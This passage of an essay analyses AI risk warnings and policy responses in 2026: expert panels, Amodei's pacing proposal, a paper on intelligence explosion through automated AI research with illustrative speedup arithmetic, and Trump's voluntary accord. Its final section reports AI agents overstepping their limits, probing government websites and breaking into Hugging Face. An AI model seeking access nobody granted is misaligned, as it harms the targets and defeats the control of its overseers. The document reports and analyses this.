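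| Latest output | Second edition, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026; full report due in 2027 |
| Recommends policies | No | No |

Both bodies have recognized experts and a direct route to governments. The UN panel presents its findings at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But neither body fully meets Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Their mandates rule out a shared policy aim, and the contributors to the Safety Report do not share beliefs about whether AI will escape control.

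Haas's theory also assumes that leaders want advice because they are uncertain. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. The governments most receptive to the panels therefore have little advanced AI to restrain. China is an important exception, since it took part in the Safety Report and voted for the UN panel's members, though neither step commits it to any limit.

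### Two appeals with different strengths

The joint appeals have policy aims. The October 2025 statement that Hinton and Bengio signed called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The signatories came from well beyond science and included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Prince Harry.

Under the October statement's condition about consensus, disagreement among experts would keep the prohibition in force, because LeCun could not end it without persuading many of the people who now disagree with him. In California, by contrast, opponents of regulation could use such disagreement as a reason to reject a bill.

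That is a clever answer to the problem of dissent, but its supporters have to defend it against objections. LeCun would say that nobody could have proved a jet engine safe before building one. The statement also doesn't define "broad". If it meant 90 percent, the threshold the organizers of the 2017 Asilomar conference used for their principles, then slightly more than a tenth of researchers could block the technology indefinitely. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 26 percent of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 25 percent or more.

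*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of leading AI companies, had a different advantage, because its signatories help build these systems and are harder to dismiss as uninformed. They asked the US government to help develop the means to slow down later, but unlike the biologists of 1974, they did not stop their own work. Most of them couldn't have paused a training run anyway, because their employers make that decision.

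### Amodei's proposal and its supporters

One of those employers made a proposal on 12 September 2026. In an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei argued that AI's capabilities had outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, describes his three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them, with access similar to that of their own risk teams.
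2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on safety benchmarks and on limits to how fast capabilities advance.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step. The second needs government help because competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so he asked for antitrust waivers. The third step is the hardest, for the same reasons that Bohr's proposal failed in 1944.

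Altman and Hassabis backed the call for a slower pace, and OpenAI also agreed to admit independent evaluators. Because executives control the computers, they can make promises that professors can't. The value of OpenAI's promise depends on what happens after an evaluator finds something alarming, since access alone doesn't give the evaluator authority to stop a training run.

Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that Amodei's warning was sensible, and that it would be foolish to build systems more intelligent than people before anyone knew how to control them. He also said most experts now expected such systems within a decade. The AI Impacts and Forecasting Research Institute surveys don't support that, since their central estimates were 2042 and 2050. Hinton's argument doesn't depend on the shorter date, and claiming agreement that doesn't exist makes it easier to attack.

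### The paper of 28 September

Sixteen days after Amodei's essay, Hinton and Bengio joined company scientists in a much more detailed warning, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), about what could happen if AI systems took over AI development. According to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark; Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz; and Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

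In 2025, Andrew Barto complained only of hasty releases, but he has now also signed a warning that superintelligent systems could irreversibly escape human control. LeCun took no part, as HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* reports.

Chan and colleagues note that only thousands of people now develop the most advanced models. Because many copies of an AI system can run at once, they argue, full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These systems would help build better successors, which would do still more research. Chan and colleagues call the possible result an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. As evidence that automation has begun, they cite Anthropic's claim that by August its systems were completing 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level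 supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

That figure is still a long way from an explosion. Suppose AI did a share s of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, one task after another. Progress would then be faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

If AI does 26 percent of the work, research speeds up by a factor of about 1.35, so a year of progress would take almost nine months. To fit a year into a month, AI would have to do about 92 percent of the work. The last few tasks that only people can do therefore greatly limit the speedup. LeCun thinks these include the conceptual breakthroughs that AI still needs. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a company might reorganize its research to avoid the tasks AI can't do.

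Even full automation might not produce an explosion, because discoveries may become harder to make. Suppose each doubling of the AI workforce's effective size requires k times as much research as the previous doubling. Because the workforce is also twice as large, each doubling takes k/2 times as long as the one before. If k is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 months and less than 7 months. If k is 3, the first three doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down. Progress speeds up only if k is below 2, and nobody has measured k for automated AI research.

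Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that Chan and colleagues name shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and long training runs as possible barriers. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome such barriers. They argue for acting now because governments might have no time to respond once an explosion began.

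They ask governments to embed auditors in AI companies and require reports on how much research the companies have automated. Their other proposals include a limit on how fast capabilities grow, the power to shut down dangerous experiments, and emergency plans. Reporting would be useful even if LeCun is right. If automation stalled at 30 or 40 percent, governments would see that in the reports and have less reason to slow anything down.

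These 22 people come closer to an epistemic community in Haas's sense than any other group that has spoken on AI. They share a causal theory and a policy aim, and some of them help run the companies they want governments to supervise. But no government asked for their advice, and some of the skeptics who could have tested their theory most severely did not take part. LeCun's absence matters less than it did in 2023, however, because the leaders of the field's main companies can no longer say that only outsiders are worried.

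### The response in Washington

Trump rejected the calls for restraint. In September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). He also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

On 29 September, the day after the paper appeared, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press describes it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

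The accord includes a weak form of what Chan and colleagues wanted. Outside auditors would look at the companies' safety practices, but the accord doesn't impose a speed limit or give the government power to stop an experiment. The paper is very unlikely to have caused the accord, since six companies signed it only a day later. Amodei's essay and the summer's incidents are more plausible influences, and the companies also had an interest in promising to supervise themselves before Congress imposed oversight.

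Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave Trump a more convenient assessment of the danger than Hinton did. NDTV Profit reports that Huang put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0 percent. His estimate covers only about four years, whereas Hinton's 10 to 20 percent has no deadline. Still, someone who expects no disaster by 2030 should hesitate to say zero, since even Ng allowed one chance in 10 million over a century.

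Hinton told NDTV that political resistance to Huang was weak in the United States because Huang "has Trump's ear" and many companies were afraid of alienating the president. That is plausible, but fear can't be the whole explanation, because Amodei and Altman publicly asked for a slower pace that same month. Their companies then signed an accord that did not require one.

There is little sign that American officials relied on LeCun. The US delegation to the UN objected to the panel's mandate and didn't mention the limits of LLMs. Trump's remarks about brakes and strong presidents didn't depend on a theory of intelligence either. Unlike Newsom in 2024, Trump didn't try to show that he was listening to scientists, so he had less need for one who agreed with him. LeCun's dissent may still have helped indirectly by making it respectable to call the warnings exaggerated.

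### What the incidents did that the warnings had not

The scientists' warnings did more than any accident to bring about the two panels. Governments commissioned the Safety Report in November 2023, six months after Hinton and Bengio signed the statement on extinction, and the General Assembly created its panel in 2025. No AI system had by then done anything like the attack on Hugging Face. The scientists therefore got governments to study the danger while it was still largely theoretical, despite LeCun's opposition.

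In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). No leading company had paused in response to the 2023 letter. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI that month over the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Olson writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of which caused no known harm.

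Hinton and Bengio had warned that agents would seek access nobody had given them, so officials and journalists already had an explanation when some agents did. Without those warnings, more people might have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure, as LeCun still does.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI laboratories lacked a basic grasp of cybersecurity. If he is right, governments have good reason to make the laboratories meet a security standard. His account of what went wrong is one of the better arguments for the international containment standards that Hinton and Bengio requested in October, though he may dislike those standards.
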